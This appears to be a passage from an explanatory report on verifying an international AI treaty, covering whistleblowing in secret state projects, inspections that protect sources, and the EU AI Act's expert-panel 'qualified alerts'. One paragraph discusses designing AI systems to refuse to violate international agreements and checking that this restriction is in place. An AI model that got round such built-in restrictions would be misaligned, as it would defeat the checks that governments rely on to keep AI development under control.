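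Whistleblowing would be hardest to rely on in a secret state project, because its managers could choose loyal staff, watch their communications and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A rival intelligence service could also invent a whistleblower, or pay a real employee to lie.

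Inspectors could guard against false reports by first looking for supporting evidence, such as missing chips or unexplained power use. They could protect a genuine source by visiting the site as part of a yearly quota or a weighted draw, so that the visit did not reveal that anyone had talked. The draft treaty's offer of asylum would help only people who could leave the country.

If automation leaves few insiders to report a secret project, the AI systems might provide some protection. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that AI systems could be designed to refuse to violate international agreements. The two think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of 2024, but that it could be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A determined government could train its systems without this restriction, so other countries would need a way to check that it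 was in place.

### Alerts from independent experts

Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act lets a panel of independent scientific experts, rather than governments, send a "qualified alert" about an AI model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for being classified as a systemic risk. It must describe the facts and its reasons, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

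The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to deal with it, under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It can ask for more information before deciding. If it takes the matter up, it can, for example, request documents and evaluate the model, and otherwise it must close the alert.

The procedure is too new to show whether experts are more willing than governments to make accusations. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the same site's *Article 90* gives 2 August as the date the panel's power to send alerts took effect. Even if the panel had sent no alerts by December, four months without one would be only weak evidence that experts are reluctant to make accusations.

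An international version would be harder to run. The EU has legal power over companies that offer models in its market, so its panel can raise a concern about a model without accusing a country. A treaty panel would often raise concerns about projects that a government owned or protected. If a Chinese scientist raised a concern about an American laboratory, many people in Washington would assume that the Chinese government had directed it. The panel would also have no intelligence service, so it would know little about a hidden project unless governments or insiders told it.

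The treaty could require support from experts of several nationalities, including at least one from the accused country, before the panel issued an alert. Such an alert would be very hard to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. But the requirement would also give the accused country's experts a veto, and their government could press them to use it. It might be better to require a large majority of the panel and let no single nationality block an alert. Once the panel issued one, the treaty staff would have to respond publicly within a fixed time. The AI Office must similarly respond within two weeks, but not publicly.

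An expert panel would probably be most useful for models that developers had already released or declared, because outside scientists could test them and compare results. For example, the panel could ask why a model was much more capable than its reported training would predict. The developer might have found a better method, made a mistake in its records or hidden part of the training. The panel could ask without knowing which, and no government would have to make the first accusation.
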